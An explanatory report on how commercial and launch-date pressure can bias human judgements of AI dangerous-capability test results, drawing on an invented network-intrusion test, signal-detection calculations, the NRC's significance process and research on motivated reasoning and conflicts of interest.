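# How commercial and schedule pressure affects safety-significance judgements in AI development

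## What it means to judge a test result safety-significant

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Many results are easy to interpret, but when one isn't, somebody has to decide whether it matters enough for safety to require action, escalation to someone more senior, or delay. This decision is a safety-significance judgement, and the people who make it often work for the company that wants to release the model. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still takes place inside the developers. This report examines how much the company's financial interests and launch dates affect what those people conclude.

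This section uses an invented case throughout. A company plans to launch a model in a week. In one of the last tests, the model has to break into a simulated office network, take over an administrator's account and copy a protected file. It breaks in and takes over the account in 3 of 10 runs, but never copies the file. In two of the other seven runs, the test server crashes partway through. Months earlier, the company set a warning line at a success rate of one in three. A model that reaches or exceeds that rate may have a dangerous ability and needs a closer look.

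Three successes in ten runs is a borderline result, which competent people could reasonably read as either dangerous or harmless. Ten runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 10% would succeed three or more times in about 7% of such tests, and a model with a true rate of 50% would succeed three or fewer times in about 17% of them. A standard 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from roughly 7% to 65%. Even if the rate were known to be exactly 30%, people could still disagree about the danger, because it depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. An attacker who can try ten times without penalty would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, while one whose first failure alerts the defenders might never get a second try.

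Someone judging a test result can miss a danger by calling a dangerous result harmless, or raise a false alarm by calling a harmless one dangerous. In the week before a launch, the false alarm is the error with immediate consequences. Commercial pressure is the judge's sense that a safety finding would hurt revenue, market position, funding or the judge's own pay and shares. Schedule pressure is the judge's sense that the finding would threaten a deadline or launch date. An evaluator who owns shares and knows the launch date is therefore under both pressures, even if no manager says anything. The two can also occur separately. For example, a university group racing towards a conference has a deadline but no customers.

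### From ten runs to a release decision

Several people exercise discretion between the test and the launch, starting before there is any result. Evaluators, the staff who design and run the tests, choose how hard to try to draw the ability out of the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, says tests should approximate what a determined attacker could extract. That means using the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps). OpenAI also treats any single attempt as a lower bound on what the model can do. In the example, the model managed 3 of 10 with the scaffold the evaluators had that week. Another two weeks of work might have raised the score to 6, but nobody will know unless someone does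 that work. A decision to stop at 3 is easy to overlook because a weak test produces no alarming result for people to argue about.

People can disagree about who these evaluators are. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

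Next the evaluators score the runs. If only the copied file counts, the model scored 0 of 10. If the captured account counts, it scored 3 of 10, or 30%, just under the warning line. If the evaluators also exclude the two crashed runs, because the model never got a fair attempt in them, it scored 3 of 8, or 37.5%, which is above the line. The evaluators could honestly defend any of these rules, but the problem is that they now know which score each one produces.

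Someone then has to decide what the score means. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, like the warning line in the example, but the verdict also rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the test was. That judgment can go either way. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI explains that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score does not establish that the ability is there. It adds that it has sometimes treated a model as over the line because it could not rule the possibility out. Three successes in ten can neither prove the ability nor rule it out, so the verdict will depend a good deal on who bears the burden of proof, those who say the system is safe or those who say it is not.

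The company then classifies the result against its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards under its safety framework. For cyberattacks, the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds, "High", covers a model that can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or can automate the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice. The upper one, "Critical", covers (among other things) a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and at Critical, development halts until the company has specified safeguards good enough for that level. The classification can therefore hold up release or development, but the definitions leave room for interpretation. For example, it may be unclear whether a simulated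 office with nobody watching the logs is a reasonably hardened target, or whether taking over the account was a whole operation or most of one.

OpenAI gives this question to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. The committee can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a deeper study with outside experts or human attackers. The deeper study is the obvious choice for a result like 3 of 10, but it may not fit into a week. More evidence can change the answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the company first said its Astra model might reach the Critical cyber level and later said that it does.

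A finding can also reach people through an alarm. Suppose that during one of the ten runs the model tried to contact a machine outside the simulated network, setting off an alarm at two in the morning. An on-call responder has to decide whether this is a safety incident or a badly configured test, how severe it is, and whom to wake. OpenAI has an incident plan with procedures for these decisions, but the responder still has to apply them with incomplete information. If the responder files the event as a configuration fault, a committee may never review it.

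The committee relies on what others report to it. At OpenAI, it receives a report with the test results and any "noteworthy observations" that affect how to interpret them. For the invented model, the report's writer decides whether two server crashes are noteworthy. The public sees less. An AI company publishes a system card with a model to report test results and safety conclusions, but OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it discloses. The published account of the invented model's test could be a single line giving a result of 30%, below the warning level.

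Executives make the release decision. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designee makes every final decision and accepts any residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The advisory group makes recommendations but cannot block a decision, and leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. A committee of the board can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Some of this may have changed since. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, describes a safety review that a model must go through before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

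OpenAI is at least clear about who decides. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that most companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps such as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final say or a veto. Only Anthropic gave any detail about a senior officer responsible for risk. The study covers only what companies have written down, and they may behave better or worse than their documents suggest.

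One way to make the last step more rigorous is to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument it can rest on: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. For the invented model, someone making the first argument would have to explain why the three captured accounts don't demonstrate the ability. Someone making the second could accept that they do and argue that the safeguards are sufficient. Either way, someone has to write down the reasoning, and readers can then challenge it.

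### How a nuclear regulator grades a finding

Other industries have made this kind of judgement for longer, and at least one has a written procedure for it. Since 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has graded its inspectors' findings at power reactors. Under the current edition of its manual, *Significance Determination Process* (2026), each finding gets one of four colours. Where the risk can be calculated, the colour depends on how much the plant's failing raised the expected frequency of reactor core damage.

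| Colour | Safety significance | Added core damage frequency, per reactor-year | What it implies about the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Safety objectives fully met |
| White | Low | Above 1 in 1,000,000, up to 1 in 100,000 | Objectives met, minimal loss of safety margin |
| Yellow | Moderate | Above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | Objectives met, significant loss of margin |
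| Red | High | Above 1 in 10,000 | Possibly an unacceptable loss of margin |

An inspector makes the first assessment. If the finding looks worse than Green, a review board normally checks that the staff agree on what went wrong, and a separate panel then decides its preliminary colour. The plant's owner can respond in writing or at a public conference before the panel makes its final decision, and can appeal afterwards. When staff disagree about how to screen a finding, the board must meet and a named director must approve the outcome. The target for the whole process is 255 days.

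Power Magazine notes that any colour above Green brings extra inspections, so an owner has reason to argue for Green. The decisive difference from the AI case is that the regulator then decides the colour, whereas an AI company both argues and decides. The NRC can also measure very different faults in a single unit, and AI developers have no comparable unit for a model that captures an account three times in ten.

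The nuclear process still involves discretion, even when risk is calculated numerically. The calculation depends partly on how long the faulty equipment was out of action. A pump that was out for ninety days adds more risk than one that was out for nine, so a dispute about when the pump failed can become a dispute about the finding's colour. The risk of some findings cannot be calculated, and NRC's *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* (2019) sets out the grounds for grading those on qualitative criteria. RadWaste Monitor's *OIG Offers NRC Improvements for Safety Inspections* (2016) reported that the agency's inspector general had that year recommended clear and consistent expectations for the staff who do the grading. The NRC's 2026 revision moved the test for whether an issue is more than minor into the structured process, expressly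 to reduce subjectivity.

One NRC rule is relevant to borderline results. Inspectors may drop an issue when it is unclear whether the plant broke any requirement and finding out would take a lot of effort, but only if they expect the issue to be of very low significance even if it proves valid. The invented AI result could not be dropped under this rule, because if the worse interpretation is correct, the model can take over networks.

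The NRC also judges how serious a finding is separately from whether anyone is guilty. When a finding leads to a formal investigation by the agency's investigators or the Department of Justice, the NRC continues grading it as normal unless the investigation interferes. A similar separation helps with AI companies, where a lenient judgement can make people suspect that somebody lied.

### Four histories behind one lenient verdict

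If the hypothetical model is released on schedule and the system card gives the network test a single line, an outsider cannot tell from this what happened inside the company.

Perhaps the evaluator wanted a harmless result. She reads the three successful runs closely, finds that the instructions in one gave away a password, and strikes that run. She never opens the seven failures, so she misses the crashes. She reports 2 of 9, or 22%, and believes it. This is biased judgement if, with no launch pending, she would have checked the failures as closely as the successes. The mechanism is usually called motivated reasoning, in which wanting a conclusion affects how someone seeks, weighs or accepts evidence. The bias is a fault in how she reached her conclusion, which may still be right. An even-handed check would have struck the crashed runs too and given 2 of 7, or 29%, which is also below the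 line.

Suppose instead that she thinks the model is dangerous, repeats the test until a batch has at most 1 success in 10, and reports only that batch. At a true success rate of 30%, about one batch in seven will have a result that low. This is deliberate concealment because she leads others to believe something she doesn't believe herself. Repeating the test would not be deliberate concealment if she sincerely thought the first batch was faulty and disclosed every batch.

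Honest errors do not require a motive. Suppose the scoring program recognises a captured account only when the model uses one particular command, so it reports 3 successes out of 10 when the true score is 6. The same bug also affects tests that the company ran when no launch was near, and it could as easily have raised scores. But an innocent bug may go unfixed for longer when it produces a welcome number, because nobody looks for it. The failure to find it is then not entirely an honest error, even though the bug itself is.

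In the last variant the judgement is sound. The safety committee tells the chief executive that the model may well have the ability. She launches anyway, with restricted access and extra monitoring, and signs a note explaining why. She has knowingly accepted a risk, as rules like OpenAI's allow her to do. One can think her reckless, and revenue may have weighed heavily with her, but it is legitimate to consider costs and benefits when deciding whether to release a model, though not when judging whether it can break into a network. If someone then files the accepted risk as "not significant", everyone who relies on the file is misinformed, and if the person who filed it knew better, this is concealment again.

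A single case can combine bias, honest error and knowing acceptance of risk. For example, a biased evaluator might understate a result, a committee might make an honest mistake because it sees only the understated version, and an executive might knowingly accept a risk that is larger than the reports show. Whether "the company" was biased or dishonest then has no clear answer, so a reviewer has to ask what each person involved believed, whether they told those who needed to know, and whether they would have believed the same thing with nothing at stake.

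It is hard to show that pressure changed a judgement. Bad outcomes are weak evidence, because a disaster can follow a reasonable judgement and years can pass without incident after a biased one. Verdicts that grow milder as launch dates approach are not enough either, because the models and their safeguards change over the same months. Evidence that pressure changed a judgement has to hold the result fixed and vary the stakes. In the cleanest test, a researcher would randomly assign evaluators to two groups and give both the same record of ten runs, telling one group that the launch is a week away and the other that no launch is planned. The researcher would then count how many in each group call the result significant. If 60% do so with no launch planned and 40% do so with one a week away, pressure changed the verdict for about one evaluator in five, although the experiment would not show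 which evaluators were affected or which group read the runs correctly. Company records rarely allow such a clean comparison. The closest they can provide is a pair of very similar results that the same people judged differently, where the stakes had changed and no other difference between the two explains the verdicts.

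## How pressure can shift a judgement without dishonesty

An evaluator under pressure can start missing more dangers while still reporting exactly what she believes. In the simplest case, she still reads the evidence correctly but wants more of it before she raises an alarm. Signal-detection theory, a branch of statistics, can show how much difference this makes.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose evaluators summarise each test in one score, with higher scores more alarming. Tests are noisy, so scores vary among harmless models, following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of dangerous models follow the same curve with a mean of 1.5. The two curves overlap, and scores in the overlap are borderline. Suppose also that 20% of models are dangerous and that missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

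The judge has to choose a decision threshold, the strength of evidence at which she calls a result safety-significant. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. If one false alarm costs 1, the average cost per model is:

cost = 0.2 × 10 × (miss rate) + 0.8 × 1 × (false-alarm rate)

The best threshold, t, is the point where a tiny increase would add as much cost in misses as it saves in false alarms. The two rates change in proportion to the heights of the two curves at t. Writing f for the height of the standard bell curve, the condition is:

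2 × f(t − 1.5) = 0.8 × f(t)

For these two curves, f(t − 1.5) / f(t) works out as e^(1.5t − 1.125). This ratio has to equal 0.8 / 2, or 0.4, so:

t = (1.125 + ln 0.4) / 1.5 ≈ 0.14

With this threshold the judge misses 9% of dangerous models and raises false alarms on 44% of harmless ones, and about two in three of her alarms would be false. This many false alarms is justified when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, because an alarm is then worth raising once the chance of danger reaches 1 in 11, which is the chance for a model that scores 0.14.

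Now suppose the launch is next week. A false alarm would delay it and lead to an awkward meeting with the product team, so the judge weighs a false alarm five times as heavily as before. The required ratio becomes (0.8 × 5) / 2, or 2, and the threshold moves to (1.125 + ln 2) / 1.5, or about 1.21. She now acts only if the chance of danger is at least 1 in 3, and she misses 39% of dangerous models and raises false alarms on 11% of harmless ones.

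Over a thousand models, missed dangers rise from 17 to 77 and false alarms fall from 356 to 90. Total harm rises by 63% under the original ten-to-one weighting but falls by 37% under the judge's new weighting, so the change looks to her like an improvement. She can still tell dangerous models from harmless ones as well as before. Her verdicts change only for scores between 0.14 and 1.21, which make up about a third of the total.

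Whether she has done anything wrong depends on who was entitled to decide how bad a delay is. If executives had openly decided that delays were five times as bad as they used to think, 1.21 would be the right threshold for their values, and they would be knowingly accepting more risk. But if the evaluator makes that change privately, the executives will take her judgement to be only about the model. They will then weigh the delay when deciding whether to launch, without knowing that she has already done so.

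Schedule pressure can also make the test worse. Suppose a rushed test brings the two average scores closer together, 1.0 apart instead of 1.5. If the threshold stays at 0.14, misses rise from 9% to 19%. A judge who knew the test had become weaker should lower her threshold to about −0.42 and accept false alarms on 66% of harmless models. A hurried team should therefore raise more alarms, which is hard to do in the week before a launch.

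### Wanting the result to be harmless

A judge could also keep her threshold at 0.14 but read every score as 1.07 lower than it is. She would reach the same verdicts as a judge who read the scores correctly but whose threshold had moved to 1.21, so nobody could tell the two apart from their verdicts alone. Misreading the scores this way is motivated reasoning, because what the judge wants has affected what she thinks the evidence shows.

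*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed psychological research on how goals affect reasoning, and distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Kunda argued that people with a directional goal still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they can find one. The bias enters when they search their memory for facts and rules that support that conclusion. They don't notice that they are recalling only part of what they know, or that with a different goal they might have justified the opposite conclusion.

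In the invented network test, the model captured an administrator's account in 3 of 10 runs. An evaluator who wants the launch to go ahead may remember a previous test in which a leaked password produced meaningless successes, but not another in which a server crash hid a real success. What she remembers is accurate, and she could defend every sentence in her report if a colleague challenged her.

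If Kunda is right that people need a justification, pressure should have little effect on how they judge clear results. If the model had captured the account and copied the file in all ten runs, the evaluator would have struggled to explain it away. Three captures in ten are much easier to explain away. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) also concludes that motivated reasoning seems particularly common when information is ambiguous. So the judge who moves her threshold and the one who misreads the score should both go wrong mostly on borderline results.

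It is less clear which motives can bias reasoning in this way. Kunda's definition covers any wish about the outcome, which would include a wish for money. Hutmacher and colleagues regard the question as unsettled and describe a rival view, that people reason this way only when a conclusion affects their sense of who they are. On that view, an evaluator who is proud to work for a company seen as careful might be more at risk than one who only owns its shares.

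A deadline can add to the problem, because hurried people fall back on shortcuts. Kunda cites experiments in which time pressure made several common biases worse, and others in which people reasoned more carefully because they expected to justify themselves. In some of these, the expectation helped only if it came before people saw the evidence. If an evaluator reads the results before she learns that a committee will question her, she may simply prepare a better defence of what she already thinks.

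The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described the difference as one between two questions (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002, *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*). When people like a claim, they ask "Can I believe this?", and the answer is usually yes because there is some evidence for almost anything. When they dislike a claim, they ask "Must I believe this?", and the answer is usually no because almost any evidence has some flaw. An evaluator who asks whether she *can* believe the model is harmless will point to the seven failed runs, but if she asks whether she *must* believe it is dangerous, she will look for mistakes in the three successes.

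There is nothing wrong with checking an alarming result hard, and the check may well find real flaws. Asking "Must I believe this?" is often a good way to reason. Dawson and colleagues found that people did better on a logic puzzle when they wanted the rule they were testing to be false. The bias comes from checking unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. This asymmetric scrutiny can do a lot of damage even if every individual check is competent.

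### Running the alarming tests again

Suppose a test detects a real danger 80% of the time and gives a false alarm on 10% of harmless models. When the test raises an alarm, the team runs it twice more and counts the alarm only if all three runs agree. This looks like ordinary scientific caution. If the runs are independent, false alarms fall to 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but detection falls to 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the team now misses nearly half of the real dangers.

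The table compares this rule with three others, again assuming that 200 of a thousand models are dangerous and that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

| Rule | Dangers detected | False-alarm rate | Dangers missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run each test once | 80% | 10% | 40 | 80 | 480 |
| Rerun alarming results twice, count only if all three agree | 51% | 0.1% | 98 | 1 | 977 |
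| Run every test three times, go with the majority | 90% | 2.8% | 21 | 22 | 230 |
| Rerun reassuring results twice, count any alarm | 99% | 27% | 2 | 217 | 233 |

Errors under the second rule do twice as much harm as errors without rechecking. Running every test three times and taking the majority result reduces both kinds of error, but needs far more testing. The last rule is as one-sided as the second, but in the opposite direction, and it does about as well as the majority rule. If misses are the more harmful error, reassuring results are the most worth rechecking, but an evaluator who hopes to launch has the least reason to reopen them.

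Most of the damage comes from requiring all three runs to agree. After two alarms and one clean run, there is still a 78% chance that the model is dangerous, yet the team would classify the model as harmless. Even after one alarm followed by two clean runs, the chance is 9%, almost exactly the 1 in 11 threshold at which an alarm is worth raising.

The same rule would be sensible in other circumstances. If only one model in a thousand were dangerous, a single alarm would be right less than 1% of the time, and it would be foolish to halt a launch without rechecking. Rechecking is also sound when the evaluator has found a specific fault, such as a leaked password, provided she looks for comparable faults in the reassuring runs. The rule is easiest to defend when the team set it before seeing any results, counts every run and holds the launch until the checks are finished. It is biased when the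 team thinks of it only after seeing an unwelcome result, or would not have rechecked a welcome result with the same weakness.

The assumption that runs are independent matters a great deal here. If the scaffold is too weak to bring out the ability, every run may fail for the same reason, and three clean results are then hardly better evidence than one. The more the runs share their faults, the less the second rule harms and the less the third and fourth help.

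### When a whole company looks away

Colleagues who share an evaluator's stake in the launch may worsen her errors instead of correcting them. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen among people who each respond sensibly to their own incentives.

A group works on a joint project, and everyone sees the same news about its prospects. When the news is bad, each person can accept it and stop, or explain it away and carry on. Carrying on wastes effort, but the person enjoys looking forward to success until the project fails. Part of each person's payoff depends on what the others do, so the appeal of denial depends on how many colleagues are already in denial.

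When carrying on after bad news does harm, colleagues who ignore the news worsen everyone's prospects, which makes the truth more painful to face and denial more tempting. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". When carrying on still has some benefit for the others, the effect reverses. Colleagues' optimism makes the bad news less bad and easier to accept, so their denial makes others less tempted to deny it. Shared optimism can then even be good for the group, as with morale in a sports team.

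Bénabou works out when the same people, facing the same facts, could settle into either shared realism or shared denial. Let q be the chance of good news, H the value of the work after good news, L its value after bad news (a negative number here), and k the share of each person's payoff that depends on the others. Both outcomes can sustain themselves, for some strength of the desire for hope, if:

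(1 − q) × (H − L) < k × (−L)

Suppose the chance of good news is 80%, with H = 10 and L = −5. The left side is 0.2 × 15, or 3. If four-fifths of each person's payoff depends on the others, the right side is 4, and the group could either face the facts or deny them. If only half depends on the others, the right side is 2.5, and only one outcome is possible for any given strength of the desire for hope. So people whose payoffs depend heavily on each other are more prone to collective denial, and Bénabou shows that a group can deny the facts even when each member would have faced them alone.

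He also considers hierarchies, where workers can lose their jobs because of a manager's mistakes but usually do the manager much less harm with their own. Workers therefore have more reason to adopt the manager's attitude to bad news than the manager has to adopt theirs, so realism or denial spreads downwards without anyone ordering it.

According to Bénabou, the businesses most at risk are those whose technology is new, complex and usually profitable but carries a small chance of disaster, and whose people cannot easily leave or sell their stake. An AI company whose staff hold shares they can't readily sell would fit this description. The model also gives a reason for a company to protect dissenters before there is any bad news, because people who have committed themselves to a hopeful view may not want to hear from anyone who doubts it.

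The model shows that sincere collective denial is possible, but not how common it is. Bénabou noted that nobody had formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm. He cites suggestive evidence from the American housing bubble, when mid-level managers in the mortgage-securities business were more likely than property lawyers or analysts of other industries to buy a house at the peak. Managers who were only pretending to believe in the market would presumably not have bought then.

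### Drifting towards the edge

A company can also become less safe without anyone deceiving themselves. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) pictured everyday work as movement within a space with three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload, and unsafe work that may lead to an accident. Managers push for lower costs, which moves the work away from financial failure. Staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from unacceptable workload. People also constantly try small variations in how they work, and under these two pressures the variations that last tend to bring the work closer to the safety boundary.

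People who weaken one layer of defence in a hazardous system often get no warning, because nothing visible happens as long as the other layers hold. How far one person can safely go depends on what people in other departments have already done, and nobody knows all of it. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable had each tried to save money or time, and their decisions together created the conditions for the accident.

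Something similar could happen with the invented network test. The evaluators skip a second week of work on the scaffold because the safety committee will look at the results anyway. The person writing the committee's report leaves out the two server crashes, assuming the evaluators would have mentioned them if they mattered. The committee doesn't ask for a deeper study, because the report mentions no problems and the company will monitor the model after release. The monitoring team then sets its alerts on the understanding that the model failed the test. Each of them saves some time by relying on colleagues, and nobody has to want a particular answer for this to happen.

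Experience may reinforce the drift. When a company delays a launch and finds nothing wrong, the false alarm is obvious within weeks, whereas a missed problem may come to light only years later or not at all. A team that learns from the errors it can see will conclude that it is too cautious and raise its threshold, even if the original threshold was right. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" describes a related process, in which a group comes to accept repeated departures from its own standard.

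Rasmussen was sceptical of two common remedies, safety margins and safety campaigns. People tend to adapt to an added margin and use it up, and campaigns counter the pressure to save money only for as long as they continue. He thought it more promising to make the boundary visible to the people working near it and let them practise dealing with it. This is hard for a dangerous ability in an AI model, because nobody knows precisely where the boundary is, and a warning line such as one success in three is a company's estimate of it.

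He relied heavily on court reports of disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. Companies that faced the same pressure but stopped in time don't produce court reports, so his evidence can show that drift occurs but not how often pressure leads to it.

### Different beliefs or different wishes?

These effects of pressure may be less common than they appear, because people can disagree about evidence without being biased. In the signal-detection example, the pressured judge's threshold was 1.21. Suppose a second judge feels no pressure and keeps the original ten-to-one costs, but believes that only about 5% of models are dangerous, not 20%. Her best threshold is also 1.21, so she would give the same verdict as the pressured judge on every model.

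She could have good reasons for her belief. Perhaps she has run this network test on twenty earlier models, and any that captured an account did so with a leaked password. When a new model succeeds, she is right to suspect another leak and to check the successes before the failures. This looks like asymmetric scrutiny, and an outsider who knew that she owned shares might well attribute it to them.

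Critics were already objecting in the 1970s that prior beliefs, rather than wishes, might explain apparent cases of motivated reasoning, and Kunda wrote her review partly in answer to them. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) applies this objection to two standard kinds of experiment. In one, people read about identical research methods that reach either a politically welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they read identical information endorsed by either a friendly or a hostile source. If people are harsher on the unwelcome version, researchers often infer that their wishes affected their reasoning. Tappin and colleagues argue that the difference could have other causes, because a surprising conclusion is a reason to doubt the method and people may honestly think one source more reliable.

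The objection weakens many claims about bias but doesn't show that the bias is absent. Hutmacher and colleagues think it plausible that prior beliefs and wishes usually both play a part. They describe a 2024 experiment in which Celniker and Ditto asked people what they believed about a policy and what they wanted to be true, then had them rate the quality of an invented study of it. Some participants knew the study's result and others did not. Beliefs and wishes both contributed to biased ratings. But the researchers measured people's wishes rather than assigning them, and some participants may have held their beliefs because of what they wanted.

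The experiment proposed earlier, in which only one of two groups of evaluators hears that the launch is a week away, has a similar problem. That group may reasonably infer that the model has already passed other safety checks. If it then judges the result more leniently, the reason could be either pressure or that inference.

A better design would change what evaluators stand to gain without telling them anything new about the model. Researchers could use records of old tests where later work has established whether the model was dangerous. Each evaluator would receive the same background and first estimate how likely such a model is to be dangerous. A coin toss in front of her would then decide whether she gets a bonus if the model is cleared for launch or an equal bonus if it is held back. A separate panel would make the launch decision from her report. The toss is random and gives no information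 about the model, so in a large enough experiment the two groups should start with the same beliefs on average.

After reading the record, each evaluator would give a probability that the model is dangerous and a verdict on whether the result is significant. If the groups gave the same probabilities but different verdicts, the bonus would have moved their thresholds. If the probabilities differed too, the bonus might have changed how evaluators read the evidence, or they might be misreporting their beliefs to win it. To tell which, the researchers could also ask for a private probability that the panel never sees, and pay for its accuracy. If the groups' private probabilities matched, that would point to deliberate misreporting, while a remaining difference would suggest that the evaluators believed what they had written.

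## Experiments on people with a stake in the answer

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports two experiments much like that one, except that people judged a company's value instead of a model's danger. Each experiment had 112 participants, mostly in their twenties, in groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent advising each. All four read the same file about the company. The buyer and seller each valued the company, their agents endorsed or corrected the valuations, and the buyer and seller then negotiated a price.

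The agents also wrote a valuation that only the experimenter saw, and were told to be as impartial as they could. A panel of eight accounting and finance professors had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent who came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3.

| | Buyers' agents | Sellers' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average private valuation, first experiment | $9.8 million | $17.6 million |
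| Average private valuation, second experiment | $11.3 million | $16.5 million |
| How far agents thought their role had moved them, first experiment | $0.1 million down | $0.9 million up |
| How far agents thought their role had moved them, second experiment | $0.6 million down | $1.1 million up |

The private valuations stayed far apart despite the bonus, so the agents seem to have believed what they told their clients. They knew their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated the effect. In the second experiment, 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the panel's figure, but only 25% were.

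Moore and colleagues also varied the agents' pay in the first experiment. Some got a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some depended on the client for extra business. Pay made no significant difference to the private valuations, but with only 56 agents spread over six combinations of side and pay, this is weak evidence that money doesn't matter. Agents on a flat fee sided with their client even though they had nothing to gain from it. If AI evaluators are similar, selling their shares might not make them impartial, because working for the company could be enough to bias them.

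Before the private valuation, the agents had seen their client's figure and advised the client in a negotiation. The figure alone doesn't explain their bias, because their role still had an effect after the researchers adjusted for the figure. But an evaluator who has never argued for a launch may find it easier to be impartial than the agents did.

### Professionals with the same evidence

People whose profession requires impartiality might be harder to sway than these volunteers. Moore and colleagues also tested 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether the company's proposed accounts complied. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half read that an outside investor had hired them. The company's auditors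 approved the accounts 29% of the time, and the investor's auditors 21%. The same rules applied to both groups, so the choice of employer changed about one verdict in twelve.

The effect could be larger in ordinary work, because these auditors had no real client and had reasons to be careful. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. The effect could also be smaller, because a difference this big would turn up by chance about 4% of the time if the employer had no effect.

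*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) found a clearer effect with a more realistic set-up. It studied forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who advise courts on how dangerous an offender is. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered free training on two standard scoring tools to experts who agreed to return for a day's paid consulting. Of the 118 who took the training, 108 came back three weeks later. Each was randomly assigned to a prosecution or defence group and spent fifteen minutes with a lawyer who claimed to work for that side. All the experts then scored the same files on sex offenders, at $100 a file, believing the work was part of a large legal case.

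One of the tools, the Psychopathy Checklist, is scored out of 40 and requires judgements such as whether the offender is superficially charming. On all three main files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The other tool, the Static-99R, requires less judgement and showed a smaller effect. The largest effect Murrie and colleagues found was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference.

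Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that the prosecution expert scored the offender more than six points higher than the defence expert did in 29% of all possible pairings, whereas normal variation would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. But scores also varied widely within each side. On one file, they ranged from about 12 to 35 for the prosecution and from about 17 to 34 for the defence, so nobody could tell from a single score whether the expert had been swayed. The Association for Psychological Science notes in *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert showed bias.

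In real trials, lawyers may pick experts who already lean their way. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) randomly assigned experts to sides to rule this out, as they explain in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*. An AI company could likewise end up with lenient evaluators by hiring people who already thought its models were harmless. The experiment suggests that evaluators who didn't start with that view could still become lenient once they worked there.

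The experts recognised this kind of bias in other people, though neither experience nor specialty predicted who was biased. Public-sector experts thought private practitioners were the vulnerable ones, older experts blamed younger ones, and newcomers blamed the experienced. Carnegie Mellon University describes related research in which doctors and financial planners showed bias when they judged conflict-of-interest policies for their own profession.

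Honest inference may explain some of the difference between the two sides. According to a forensic psychologist's account, which RSOL Wisconsin reposted as *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), the lawyer told the prosecution's experts that the offenders his side brought to trial were a select group, more likely than others to reoffend. He told the defence's experts that not every sex offender poses a high risk. He hinted to both groups that more work might follow if the consultation went well. An expert who believed the prosecutor therefore had a reason, apart from wanting more work, to read an ambiguous file as more alarming.

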